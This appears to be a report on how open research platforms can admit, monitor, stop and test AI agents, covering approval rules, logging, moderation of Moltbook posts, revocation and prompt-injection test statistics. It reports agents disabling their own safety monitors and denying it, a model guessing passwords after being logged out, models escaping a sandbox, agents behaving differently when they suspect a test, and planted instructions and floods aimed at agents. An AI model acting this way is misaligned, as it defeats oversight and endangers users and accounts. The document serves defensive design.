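By May 2026, agents had set 11 records on a list of 15 problems. One concerned the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 582 spheres for about 40 years, before more recent work raised that to 593. One group's agent submitted a promising arrangement of 594 spheres that still overlapped slightly. Another agent, KawaiiCorgi, reduced the overlaps to almost zero. It then found that certain products of the coordinates were close to whole numbers and made them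 exact, which produced a valid arrangement. Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend the method to 604 spheres.

The verifiers needed repeated repairs. For the kissing number, the difference between a valid and an invalid arrangement could be smaller than the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic, so the team switched to 80-digit arithmetic. It also fixed errors that let invalid solutions through. Agents that search hard for a high score will tend to find such errors, because exploiting one may be easier than solving the problem. EinsteinArena's staff therefore have to maintain the verifiers, even though they don't have to judge the strangers who submit work.

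Anonymity does little harm here, because a bad submission uses a little of the platform's computing time and cannot alter anyone else's solution. The discussions are less secure, since no verifier can check whether advice is sound, and a post that passes the filter could still mislead the agents that read it.

The same approach may fail for work that a program cannot check, such as a dataset that somebody may have invented. Bianchi and colleagues say their results do not yet show that the design would work for formal proofs, algorithm design or computational biology. Formal proofs look like the easiest of these, because proof-checking programs already exist. In much of biology, somebody has to judge the work or repeat the experiment. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* quotes a computational biologist, Natasha Latysheva, who expects scientists to start their day by reviewing what their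 agents did overnight. On an open platform, volunteers would have to review the work of strangers' agents.

A repository can still copy part of the design. It could let anonymous agents report files that do not open and submit calculations that its own software can repeat, but require a registered operator for any other action.

### Which actions need a person's approval

Human approval is worth the time when a mistake would be costly and software cannot recognise it. The best person to ask is usually whoever would bear the loss. A repository's staff can rarely tell whether a corrected dataset is right, but its owners probably can. Asking them also leaves less work for staff. A research repository could start with these rules:

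| Request | Who approves it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Post a labelled comment | Nobody | The agent is within its quota |
| Replace a dataset that only the user owns | Nobody | The old version stays available |
| Replace a dataset with several owners | Another owner | Approval covers one file and one version |
| Spend money | The person who pays | Approval names the amount and recipient |
| Send a first message to someone outside the platform | Staff | The recipient has not opted out |
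| Get a new credential or wider permissions | Staff | The new access has an end date |
| Delete a record permanently | Not open to agents | A person does it directly |

An approval should cover only what the person saw, as with the payment mandates described earlier. If an owner approves a corrected file, the gateway should store that file's fingerprint and reject any other file.

Zhou and Zhang suggest reducing the number of approval requests by grouping related actions and reusing approvals within clear limits. For example, an owner could answer one request to replace 12 named files by Friday, rather than 12 separate requests. But people may read the summary of a group and skip the list of actions, so groups should be small enough to check and should not mix routine changes with risky ones.

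### When requests outnumber reviewers

One agent system that Tallam describes carried out 79.5% of actions automatically, blocked 14.4% and sent 6.1% to a person. In the first trial of the invented repository introduced earlier, 20 agents together make 1,000 write actions a day, so at the same rate a person would have to review 61 requests. At two minutes each, that would take one person about two hours. Once the repository is fully open, 2,000 agents would produce 6,100 requests a day, enough to occupy about 25 people for eight hours each.

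Delays start to grow before reviewers reach their limit. In the simplest model of a queue, where requests arrive at random and take varying times to decide:

average time to a decision, in working days = 1 ÷ (requests staff can decide per day − requests that arrive per day)

A reviewer who spends two minutes on each request and works 400 minutes a day can decide 200 requests a day. If 100 arrive each day, the average time to a decision is four minutes. It rises to 40 minutes at 190 requests a day and to a full working day at 199. At 300, the backlog grows by 100 a day, so after 20 working days a new request waits ten working days. Agents may send requests in bursts, which would make the delays longer than these estimates.

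Reviewers under this pressure may work faster. To clear 300 requests in the same 400 minutes, they would have to average 80 seconds each. The log would still show that a person approved every action, even if nobody had read the requests properly. Staff can test for this by occasionally adding harmless requests that reviewers should refuse and recording how many they refuse.

Some institutions stop accepting submissions instead. The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld did so in 2023 because AI had generated so many of them, according to an essay reposted by SoylentNews. That protected the editors but also shut out honest writers. The essay reports similar surges in AI-generated material at newspapers, courts and academic journals, and says some institutions now use AI to sort what they receive. Sorting can put urgent requests first, but if a platform also lets the sorting software approve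 requests, people no longer approve them.

An attacker could also flood reviewers with hundreds of plausible requests so that a harmful one slips through. The platform can reduce this risk by limiting each operator to a few pending requests. It should refuse any request that nobody answers in time, because automatic approval would reward whoever created the backlog. When the queue passes a set length, the platform should lower agents' quotas until reviewers catch up.

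### Actions aimed at people outside the platform

Some actions affect people who have no account on the platform and never agreed to deal with its agents. One example is iLands, where people create agents that have their own identities, memories and goals and can sell services to pay for the computing they use. It opened to the public on 27 July 2026 and had more than 81,000 active agents by 25 September, according to Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026), which summarises a report in Nature.

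In September, iLands agents sent large numbers of emails to journalists, lawyers and academics. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists some of the offers 404 Media received, including a $20 fact-check and a paid explanation of what an AI agent is. Jeff Sebo, who studies AI consciousness at New York University, told 404 Media that he had received about 40 emails in a week. Nearly all began by mentioning his research, and most asked for a donation or offered paid work. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), the freelance journalist Ernie Smith describes getting more than a dozen messages in three days. Many of the agents offered to do his kind of work for about $25.

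Some requests carried more risk than ordinary spam. Mint reports that an agent asked Adrian Barnett of Queensland University of Technology for data on possibly fraudulent research papers. The agent identified itself as AI and said it would not share the data. Barnett refused because the data was sensitive and he did not know where it would end up. He knew he was dealing with AI because the agent had disclosed it, but he had no way to check its promise.

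Kaixin Tang, the founder of iLands, apologised to Sebo and said the company had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails". If that is right, many agents chose the same person independently, perhaps because his research made him an obvious contact. A quota for each agent would not have prevented this, because one researcher could receive 81,000 messages even if every agent could email a person only once. A quota for each operator would not be enough either, because the agents belonged to many different people.

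The platform also has to limit how many messages each recipient gets from all its agents combined. With a limit of one first message a week per recipient, Sebo would have received one email instead of about 40. The platform also needs a single opt-out list and must check it before any agent sends a message. After the complaints, iLands added an option to unsubscribe from all its agents' emails. Koebler quotes Tang as saying the company was still reviewing rate limits and ways to prevent several agents from contacting the same person.

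An unsubscribe link still requires people who never joined to opt out. A research platform can instead let an agent contact only people who have invited it, with staff approving any exceptions. This would block some useful messages, such as a warning that a paper contains an error. The agent could post the warning on the paper's page instead, and the platform could send the author one weekly summary of such reports.

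Staff may overlook some of the ways their platform contacts outsiders. A comment, an invitation to collaborate, or a request for data may trigger an email to a paper's author. These emails should all count towards the recipient's limit. The platform should also hide email addresses from agents, because an agent that collects them can write to people through another service, where the platform's limits don't apply.

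## Watching what agents do and post, and stopping them

An agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions or quotas. For example, a comment urging other agents to install malware passes the same gateway checks as any other comment. Staff need a record of what each agent did, a way to find harmful posts among thousands of ordinary ones, and a rehearsed procedure for stopping an agent and repairing the damage. Automatic screening makes many mistakes, so a platform should use it mainly to hold posts for a person to check, and rarely to delete them.

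### What to record for each action

The log should include refused requests as well as accepted ones, because a run of refusals may mean an agent is probing for weaknesses. Each entry needs a time, a request number and the following six items.

| Item | What the platform stores | What staff use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Its account and the identifier of its token | Stopping the right agent |
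| Operator | The registered operator | Contacting someone and finding the operator's other agents |
| User | The person who delegated the task, if any | Telling that person what the agent did in their name |
| Permission used | The rule or approval that allowed or blocked the request | Finding permissions that are too wide |
| Input source | The pages and messages the platform sent the agent beforehand | Tracing a prompt injection to the post that contained it |
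| Result | The full details of the request, and what changed | Reversing the change |

A draft standard covers much of this list. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) proposed it in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, and a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has since adopted it. The July version (IETF, 2026) sets a minimum of seven items to log, including the agent, the person it acts for, the action it requested and the decision. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that this minimum includes the action but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. Staff who read only "send message, allowed" in a log could not tell whom to warn.

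The platform can record what it sent to an agent, but not what the agent read elsewhere or how it reasoned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says the agent's developer should log its inputs, tool calls and reasoning. A platform's terms can require operators to keep these logs for a set time and hand them over after an incident.

Staff should check an operator's records before relying on them, because the agent may have written them itself and, as tests by Pirch and colleagues showed, an outsider may be able to alter them. In an invented example from Zhao, a firm says that a person approves every external email. Its agent's log supports this claim, showing that a user confirmed one such email in the chat window. The mail server delivered the email, but the server that issues permissions has no record of any approval.

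### Keeping the log complete and private

The log should be kept on a separate system that accepts new entries but no edits, and the machines that handle agents' requests should have no password that lets them change it. Alerts need the same protection. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had disabled or weakened their own monitoring during internal coding jobs, and that one then denied it.

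Linking log entries by hashes exposes later changes to the log but cannot reveal an action that nobody logged. Zhao proposes comparing the log with a second record that the agent does not write. A repository could run a nightly program that compares the log with changes in the content database. A change without a log entry suggests that something bypassed the gateway, while an entry without a change may mean that a request failed partway through. The comparison still misses actions that appear in neither record.

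A detailed log also creates a privacy risk. If an agent works for a named user, the list of pages it read is close to that user's reading history and might reveal an illness or an unpublished idea. The IETF draft recommends logging a token's identifier or hash instead of the token, so that someone who steals the log cannot act as the agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also recommends encrypting sensitive fields, allowing access only for stated purposes and limiting how long the data is kept. A repository might keep reading records for 30 days and records of changes for a year, and extend either only for an open investigation. Shorter periods protect users better but make slow attacks harder to trace.

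Different people need to see different parts of the log. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes that auditors see policy versions and the scope of each credential, while a person affected by an action sees only that action, the claimed basis for it, who is responsible and how to seek a remedy.

### What 10a Labs found on Moltbook

In *When Agents Talk* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs studied what agents post when almost nobody moderates them. It collected 228,684 posts that about 39,500 accounts published on Moltbook from 28 January to 13 February 2026.

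A language model first separated the benign posts from the rest. It then labelled each remaining post as toxic (open hostility), manipulative (covert pressure, such as false authority or urgency) or malicious (scams, theft of credentials, harmful commands). A post that fitted several labels got the most serious one. Experts checked about 400 posts across the categories and refined the model's instructions, and a security specialist reviewed the posts flagged as malicious.

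| Category | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 186,891 | 81.72% |
| Toxic | 8,453 | 3.70% |
| Manipulative | 29,449 | 12.88% |
| Malicious | 3,378 | 1.48% |
| Harmful, but without a second label | 513 | 0.22% |

The four harmful groups add up to 18.28% of all posts. That total is less reliable than the malicious figure because most of it is manipulative posts, the category on which the experts and the model disagreed most. 10a Labs warns that this category may be too broad. The malicious figure may be too low, since the specialist reviewed posts the model had flagged but not the many it had labeled benign.

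*Form Without Function* used another method, classifying about 2.5 million Moltbook posts and comments by their similarity to examples that people had labelled. It rated 27.6% as toxic, manipulative or malicious. The malicious share alone was 7.2%, nearly five times that in the 10a Labs study. Its data covered a longer period and consisted mostly of comments, so the two studies are not directly comparable. A platform should measure its own rate before it hires reviewers.

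Harmful posts appeared in ordinary discussions of trading, automation and agent tools, so moderators could not have solved the problem by closing a few bad forums. One post offered free access to a commercial model through an unfamiliar server, whose owner could have read everything an agent sent. Another gave a command for joining a project, and that one line would have run a stranger's program on the agent's machine.

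10a Labs measured only exposure. It counted posts that agents could have read but did not test whether any agent obeyed them. People may also have written some of the posts through agent accounts, although a harmful instruction from a person is just as dangerous to an agent that reads it.

The study also documents two flooding campaigns on 31 January 2026 from two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, which probably had the same operator. At 15:49 UTC, thehackerman's version of a slogan appeared 199 times in one minute. In the main flood, at 16:06, Hackerclaw posted 4,999 times in one minute. The second campaign began at 16:33 and added 1,884 posts over several hours, with text disguised as system commands to make agents upvote and follow. The two campaigns produced 7,179 posts, about 3% of everything in the study.

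### How many flags a detector would raise

Suppose a detector catches 95% of malicious posts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These rates are assumed, not measured from a real product. The detector would give these results on the Moltbook figures.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 3,209 | 169 | 3,378 |
| All other posts | 2,253 | 223,053 | 225,306 |
| Total | 5,462 | 223,222 | 228,684 |

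The detector would flag about 5,460 posts in seventeen days, or 321 a day, and about 59% of those flags would be correct. The rest would be false alarms because, although the detector wrongly flags only one ordinary post in a hundred, there are 67 ordinary posts for every malicious one. It would still miss about ten malicious posts a day.

The share of correct flags depends on how common malicious posts are. On a better-run platform with a tenth as many, only about 12% of the same detector's flags would be correct. If the detector instead wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary posts on Moltbook, it would raise about 850 flags a day, of which 22% would be correct. Buyers should therefore ask how often a detector wrongly flags ordinary posts, as well as what share of attacks it catches.

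If each reviewer can check 200 flags a day, the pace assumed earlier for approval requests, the 321 flags need two reviewers every day. Agents also post at weekends, so this means 14 shifts a week, which requires three people working up to five shifts each. With that team, a post flagged in the evening waits until morning. Keeping a reviewer on duty around the clock would take 21 eight-hour shifts a week, which requires five people, before allowing for holidays and illness.

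*Form Without Function* counted about five comments for every post on Moltbook. If comments were flagged at the same rate as posts, they would add about 1,600 flags a day and require eight more reviewers on each day's shift. A platform that cannot afford the extra reviewers can screen only comments that contain links, commands or requests for credentials, but it will miss other harmful ones.

A flood of posts would overwhelm even a large team. If the detector flagged 95% of the 4,999 posts from that one minute, one reviewer would need about 24 working days to read them. Software should group near-identical posts so that a reviewer can decide once for the whole group. Because agents can write each post differently, staff also need to be able to hold everything from one account or operator.

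### Blocking, delaying or labelling

Blocking every flagged post automatically would remove about 133 legitimate posts a day. Many would probably come from security researchers, who often quote an attack to warn others about it. Automatic blocking makes sense only at a much stricter setting. For example, a setting that caught 60% of malicious posts and wrongly flagged one ordinary post in 10,000 would block about 120 posts a day, one or two of them by mistake. Authors would still need a quick way to appeal.

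Delaying the post is the better default for the remaining 200 flags. When a reviewer is on duty, a legitimate author waits a few minutes, and nobody acts on a malicious post in the meantime. Even if staff publish most posts immediately, they should hold any that ask the reader to run a command, install software or hand over a credential.

A label leaves the post in place with a warning. That suits rude or doubtful posts when the readers are people, who can judge for themselves, but an agent may read the warning and still follow an instruction in the post. On Moltbook, agents largely ignored general advice until it became a step in the checklist they followed, according to *Form Without Function*. A platform can show a labelled post to people but leave it out of the feed it sends to agents.

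A determined attacker can submit variations until one gets through, so a detector will probably perform worse after launch. Staff can measure the decline by reading a random sample of the posts that the detector passed. At Moltbook's volume of about 13,450 posts a day and the assumed rates, a daily sample of 100 would contain a missed malicious post only about once in two weeks, but a sudden rise in missed posts would still be a clear warning.

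### Which signals suit which fault

Screening checks posts one at a time, so it misses faults that appear only in the pattern of an agent's actions. Each kind of pattern needs its own signal.

**Bursts of posts reveal floods and agents stuck in a loop.** The 199 posts at 15:49 came 17 minutes before the main flood on Moltbook. An automatic pause on any account that posted 20 times in a minute would have stopped that earlier burst within seconds. The pause is also safe, because an honest operator loses only a little time. An attacker can avoid it by posting slowly.

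When many accounts act alike, one party may be using them to manipulate votes or make a discussion look busier than it is. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) counted a coordination episode whenever at least a set number of agents acted on the same post within a set number of minutes. On Moltbook, 98.33% of these episodes ended within a day, so a weekly review would find nearly all of them too late. Posts with these episodes received about six times as much early interaction as similar posts without them, though the comparison cannot show that coordination caused the difference.

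Agents that share a model or run on the same timer can act alike innocently, so acting alike does not prove bad intent. Nobody checked whether the accounts in these episodes were working together. Staff should therefore ignore the suspect votes and look for a shared operator rather than ban the accounts. Simpler checks can find crude cases. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) looked for repeated comments and for threads where a few accounts wrote most of the comments. The 33,578 posts it found were 0.8% of the total but held about half of all stored comments.

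**A sudden change in behaviour can be a sign of a hijacked agent or a stolen token.** The platform compares an agent's requests with its past behaviour, such as the hours it works, the actions it takes and the files it opens. If an agent has posted comments for a month and then tries to download 300 datasets, the platform should pause it even if it has permission. But new agents have no history, and an operator's legitimate update can look like a hijacking. If operators announce updates beforehand, staff can rule out many false alarms.

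User reports are the best way to find faults that software cannot recognise, such as invented data or a false accusation. But they arrive slowly, and a group can use them to silence an opponent. Agents may hardly report anything. Only 1,084 of 6.7 million Moltbook comments received a downvote, according to *Form Without Function*. A platform needs a report button that people can use without an account, and someone to read the reports every day.

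### The stopping procedure

Once a signal looks serious, staff should take these steps in order. The first steps are quick and limit further damage, while the later ones need more care.

| Step | How it can fail | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pause the agent | Tasks already in a queue still run | The database has changes dated after the pause |
| 2. Revoke its tokens | Some servers continue to accept them | A test request with a revoked token succeeds |
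| 3. Pause the operator's other agents | The operator has more agents under another name | The same text, links or targets continue from other accounts |
| 4. Roll back the damage | Restoring an old copy erases other people's work | Edits listed in the log are missing from the restored page |
| 5. Notify those affected | The message reaches only an agent, or nobody | No person confirms receipt |
| 6. Decide on return | The original fault is still there | The agent fails a repeat of the test, or triggers the same alert again |

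A pause comes first because the person on call can apply it on suspicion and lift it if the alarm was false. The platform must enforce the pause at its own gateway, including for queued uploads and scheduled posts. Asking the operator to stop the agent is not enough. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used programs for building agents, and none guaranteed that an agent would take no further action after its run was paused, cancelled or timed out.

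An agent's requests can still take effect after servers confirm that they have received notice of its revocation. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) built a system in which two servers received notice of each revocation, and each had to pass it on to four of the eight gateways that checked agents' permissions. When they cut the link between one server and its gateways, both servers confirmed that they had received and stored the notice, but 112 of 225 later requests still took effect. The share was about half because they had cut off half the gateways, so it does not indicate how often revocation fails in practice.

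A repeat of the revocation test used an agent that chose its own next step. When the revocation reached every gateway, the gateways refused all 31 of the agent's later requests. When it reached only some gateways, the agent got 344 requests through and made 145 changes. A platform should therefore count a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed it and the content database shows no further changes.

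A server cannot receive revocations while it is cut off from the list of revoked tokens. If it has had no contact with the list for 60 seconds, it should refuse all agents' writes until contact returns. This will sometimes stop honest agents during a network fault, which is acceptable on a repository but might not be on an emergency service. Checking a central list at every request is simpler but adds a delay each time, as *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) explains.

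The Moltbook floods illustrate the third step. Pausing only thehackerman after the burst at 15:49 would have left Hackerclaw free to post 4,999 times. But if the operator is a company with thousands of customers, pausing all its agents may harm many who did nothing wrong. Staff can first pause only the action that caused the problem, such as posting, and leave reading open. They should review any wide pause within hours.

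Rollback is the step most likely to look successful when it has failed. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) compared restoring an old copy of a file, which erases later edits, with merging the changes. Merging preserved other people's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. In a similar database test, removing a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had since added to it, and the database then looked as it had before the agent acted. To confirm a rollback, staff therefore have to check that every later edit by another account is still there, because comparing the result with the old copy would not reveal the loss.

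Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for fully reversing an action. Someone must have saved the earlier state, the person reversing the action must be able to restore it, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A public post usually fails the third condition within minutes. Staff should decide beforehand which actions count as reversible, because people disagree. When Sufi used an AI system to help him review 148 ratings in the pair's own draft list, he agreed with only 75 and judged most of the other actions harder to reverse than the draft had rated them.

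Notices should go to the people whose content the agent changed, the user it acted for, and the operators of other agents that read its posts. These operators are the easiest to forget, and staff can identify them only if the log records what the platform sent to each agent. The notice should identify the harmful post by number rather than repeat its text, because the operator's agent may read the notice first. Operators can then search for the post's text in their agents' memories, which the platform cannot clean.

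Before a paused agent returns, its operator should explain the cause and show what has changed. The agent's own account of what happened is weak evidence, so the platform should check it against its own log. The agent can then repeat the task that went wrong, this time on a test copy of the site, and return with a low quota for a few weeks. If nobody can find the cause, the agent should return only with read-only access. An operator who disagrees should be able to appeal to someone who did not order the pause.

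### What a platform owes its readers

Operators choose to send their agents to a public site and remain responsible for protecting them. But only the platform can see when the same hidden command appears in 400 threads and remove it from all of them at once. The platform therefore has a duty to take reasonable care, though it cannot promise that everything it publishes is safe to read.

A platform taking reasonable care tells operators plainly that posts may contain hostile instructions. It also sends each post with its author and screening status in separate fields, so that agents' software can filter posts. Operators who study attacks could choose to receive flagged posts as well. People who rely on an agent's summary of the site need the same information, since they may never see the warning on the original page.

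The platform's own instructions to agents need the most care. Every half hour, Moltbook's agents fetch a checklist from the site and follow it. *Form Without Function* reports that posts fell by 48% after Moltbook redesigned the checklist around 1 March 2026 to tell agents not to post just because time had passed. The comparison includes only four days after the change, but it suggests that the checklist strongly affects what agents do. An attacker who altered it could direct much of the site's population within half an hour. Platforms should avoid such files if they can. Otherwise, two people should approve every change, and the platform should sign the file so that agents can verify it.

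### What public records add

The security log has to stay private, so readers need another way to judge agents' work. *Symposium* (Pratt, 2026) proposes a permanent record for small research communities that use agents. Each entry, such as a dataset, an analysis or an argument, has a named publisher and a date, and nobody can change it. A correction is a new entry that names the old one and gives the reason for replacing it. An argument must state its assumptions and cite its evidence precisely, down to a single table cell.

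Such a record would help most after a mistake. If an agent's dataset turned out to be wrong, staff could search for every paper that cited it and notify the authors. With ordinary editing, the dataset might change without notice while papers based on the old version remained. Readers could also see how often an operator's agents had corrected themselves, which is better evidence than votes.

Symposium relies on its members to judge whether an entry is true. That may work in a laboratory where people know each other, but a public repository would still need screening and reviewers. Pratt illustrates the system with invented entries, so its effect on real agents' work is unknown.

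Permanence also conflicts with safety. A repository has to be able to remove a patient's data or a working attack, even if other papers cite the entry that contains it. It can delete the content and leave a public notice with the entry's number, publisher, date and the reason for removal.

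## Testing agents and widening access in stages

A platform with working controls still knows little about the agents that apply to join. It can test each agent on a copy of the site, then give a small group real access and count what goes wrong. Neither method proves that an agent is safe, because the agent may meet attacks the testers didn't think of, and its operator may wait for wider access before misusing the agent. Platforms should use tests to turn away careless agents, widen access in steps they can reverse, and keep irreversible actions closed even to agents with the best records.

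### Four tests before admission

The pre-opening checklist covers the platform's own controls, while the pre-admission tests cover the agent. For these tests, the agent's operator connects it to a copy of the site filled with invented data. The pass marks below are suggestions.

| Behaviour | What the tester does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying platform rules | Sets 50 ordinary tasks, some of which are quicker to finish by breaking a posted rule, such as the rule that agents label their comments | The agent keeps every rule, or stops and asks |
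| Resisting planted instructions | Hides 300 different instructions in comments, papers and file names that the agent has to read | The agent carries out none of them |
| Stopping on command | Orders the agent to stop in the middle of a job, then revokes its token | The agent starts nothing new and does not look for another way in |
| Staying within quota | Sets a job that needs 80 comments when the quota is 50 | The agent stops at the limit and reports the job as unfinished |

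The platform's gateway already enforces quotas and revocation, so an agent cannot exceed its limits by ignoring them. The last two tests show how the agent reacts when the platform denies it access. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's tests, Anthropic describes an early version that guessed passwords after it was accidentally logged out of a service. An agent that responds to a revoked token by guessing passwords endangers every account on the site. The finished model scored better on overall alignment than its predecessors but ignored explicit constraints slightly more often than Claude Mythos 5, so a good general score does not replace testing an agent against the platform's own rules.

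The platform's staff, or an outside tester they choose, should run the tests. Operators can rehearse on their own machines, but they want to pass and could tune an agent to attacks they have already seen, so staff should keep the planted instructions secret and replace them regularly. Anthropic similarly warns that a model may resist a fixed set of known attacks but remain vulnerable to new ones. It stopped reporting one outside benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

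Testing need not take much staff time. Each planted instruction can ask for something harmless that software can detect, such as posting a particular word, so a program can count the failures. Several small platforms could share the work of writing new instructions, though each platform that joins makes the instructions more likely to leak.

An agent may also behave better when it suspects a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, voiced suspicions of a test more frequently than their recent predecessors. According to Anthropic, it is therefore harder to predict how the two models will behave in real use. Staff can partly correct for this by repeating some tests on the live site after admitting the agent, using harmless instructions shown only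 to that agent. The platform should disclose these tests to operators in the terms of admission.

### What exactly the platform approves

Platforms should approve a particular combination of model, surrounding software, instructions and operator, not just a model. The surrounding software includes the agent's tools, memory and safeguards, and it can matter as much as the model. When professional testers attacked Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser, 31.5% of their attempts succeeded without extra safeguards, and 0.08% succeeded with Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which inspect incoming pages and block dangerous actions.

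The named model may not produce all of an agent's answers. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older model answers instead, according to Help Net Security. The block covers most biology research tasks, so a repository of biology papers should test a Fable agent on biology, where the older model may do much of the work.

The platform sees only an agent's requests, so it has to rely on the operator to declare what is behind them and to report changes. These changes should void the approval:

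| Change | What staff repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model or version, including an automatic upgrade by the developer | All four tests |
| Safeguards removed or weakened | All four tests |
| A newly installed add-on or tool | Planted instructions and platform rules |
| A new memory system, or helper agents | Planted instructions and stopping |
| New standing instructions | Platform rules |
| A new kind of task | A separate application for that task |
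| A new operator | The identity checks, then a fresh start under review |

Model upgrades warrant a full retest because versions with similar names can behave very differently. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

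An upgrade can also improve one behaviour and worsen another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. But when Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. An agent using the new model might resist a stranger's hidden commands better but follow a malicious operator's orders more often.

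Add-ons bring other people's code and instructions into an agent that has passed testing. Cisco's security researchers tested one third-party add-on for OpenClaw and found that it sent data out and injected instructions without the user's knowledge. The operator who installs such an add-on may be honest.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, notes that a genuine test result may no longer apply if the agent or its surroundings have changed since the test. Shajari's system records which evidence supports each permission and rechecks only the evidence that a change affects. Shajari tested it only on simulated trading, but the principle suits a platform with few staff. Operators would stop reporting changes if every corrected typing error in an agent's instructions meant a month's wait.

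Some agents rewrite their own instructions, skills and memory as they work, so no single change triggers a review. A platform can instead let their approval expire, perhaps after 90 days, and renew it only if they pass testing again.

### What passing does not guarantee

A single good score on a prompt injection test may reveal little about an agent's security. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only weakly more robust.

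Attackers in the contest could read the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for, so its success rates don't show how often attacks succeed in real use. But an attacker on an open platform can reach thousands of agents with one comment. Dziemian and colleagues also found attack wordings that worked in 21 of the scenarios and against several families of models, so an attack that succeeds on one agent may well succeed on others.

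Newer models resist attacks better. On a later benchmark from Gray Swan, the security company that ran the contest, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. If 2,000 agents read the same hostile comment, about four would obey it at a 0.2% rate and about 62 at a 3.1% rate. These are averages, and agents that share a model may respond alike, with most obeying the comment or most refusing.

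A good result in one setting may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 prompt-injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model controlled a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside prompt-injection benchmark, also from Gray Swan. But the July system card showed that 29.7% of attacks on Mythos 5 in a browser succeeded without safeguards. A platform should therefore test agents through the interface they will use on the site, whether that is its programming interface or a browser.

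Testers should also count both the attack attempts that succeed and the scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. In one coding test of Opus 5, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but 13 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success in 200 attempts. The per-attempt rate is relevant when an attacker gets a single try, but the scenario count matters more on a site where anyone can keep posting variations.

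With the strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treats this as a possible solution to the problem. The result is excellent, but it still allows some risk, which a simple calculation can estimate.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails each trial with probability *p* and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately:

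highest plausible failure rate = 3 ÷ number of clean trials

This bound is known as the rule of three. If the true failure rate were higher, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call it a 95% confidence bound. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate is probably below 1%, which is why the test above uses 300 planted instructions. One failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

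For the 129 clean browser scenarios, the bound is 2.3%, assuming future attacks resemble those in the test. Each scenario was attempted ten times, but counting all 1,290 attempts separately would make the result look ten times stronger than it is, because attempts on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. In the Opus 4.6 figures, more than a fifth of attackers had still not succeeded after 200 attempts, whereas 200 independent attempts with a 17.8% chance each would almost certainly include a success.

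The same problem affects a live trial. In the invented repository's first trial, 20 agents each make 50 write actions a day, for a total of 14,000 over 14 days. If staff check them all and find nothing harmful, they can estimate by the rule of three that fewer than about 0.02% of actions are harmful.

But an agent's 700 actions share a model, instructions and an operator, so they are not 700 independent pieces of evidence. A standard correction from survey statistics allows for this:

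effective sample = total actions ÷ (1 + (actions per agent − 1) × correlation)

The correlation measures how much one agent's actions resemble each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With an assumed correlation of 0.05, the divisor is 1 + 699 × 0.05 = 35.95. The 14,000 actions then count as about 389 independent ones, and the bound rises to 0.77%. Combining the two formulas gives only an approximation, but it changes the decision. At full opening, with 100,000 write actions a day, an increase in the harmful share from 0.02% to 0.77% would raise the number of harmful actions from about 21 a day to 770.

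The correction also shows that running a trial for longer adds little. Another 14 clean days with the same 20 agents would raise the effective sample only from 389 to 395. Testing 40 agents for the original 14 days would double it to about 779 and halve the bound. The formula assumes that agents are independent, but staff may learn little more from 20 copies of one agent than from a single copy, so they should choose agents with a mixture of models and operators.

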